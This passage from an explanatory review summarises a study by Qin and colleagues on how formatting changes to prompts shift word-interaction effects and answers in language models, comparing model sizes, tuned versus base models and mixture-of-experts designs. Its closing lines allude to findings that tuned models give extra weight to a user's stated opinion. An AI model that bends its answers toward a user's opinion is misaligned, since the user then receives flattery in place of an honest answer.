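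Qin and colleagues changed only the formatting of the prompt, for example by replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". On a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model's answer switched from dogs to chickens. In other cases, many interactions changed while the answer stayed the same, so counting switched answers would miss those changes.

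Their measure of sensitivity takes each important interaction and calculates

change = difference between the two effects ÷ average size of the two effects

It then averages these changes over interactions, prompts and questions. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and any change of sign counts as 2, even if one of the effects is tiny. The model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the most stable model, to 1.75 for the base Mistral 7B. An average of 1.27 would result if every interaction grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5.

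Sensitivity fell with size within each model series, and nearly all tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions. Qin and colleagues attribute the tuned models' lower sensitivity to supervised fine-tuning, although many released chat models have also had preference training. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than ordinary ones, even with a similar number of active parameters. This may help explain why Li and colleagues found larger position gaps in direct answers from the two mixture-of-experts Qwen3 models than from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

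The improvement came mainly from *low-order* interactions, which involve up to a third of the words in the question and its options. *High-order* interactions, which involve more than two thirds of the words, were the least stable and hardly improved with size or tuning. The question about eggs has 13 such words, so both examples above are low-order because they involve no more than four.

Sharpening alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Qin and colleagues scale each effect relative to the largest one. Their measure cannot distinguish a stable credence from trained insensitivity. More stable interactions mean that the words of the question support the answer more consistently, which a stable credence would produce. But Qin and colleagues suggest that tuned models have learned what the formatting is for and focus on the relevant words, which is closer to trained insensitivity.

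Unlike an opinion or an anchor, the formatting changes also do not point to any answer. A tuned model could learn to ignore capital letters and separators while giving more weight to what a user says, which would reconcile these results with those of Chen and colleagues.
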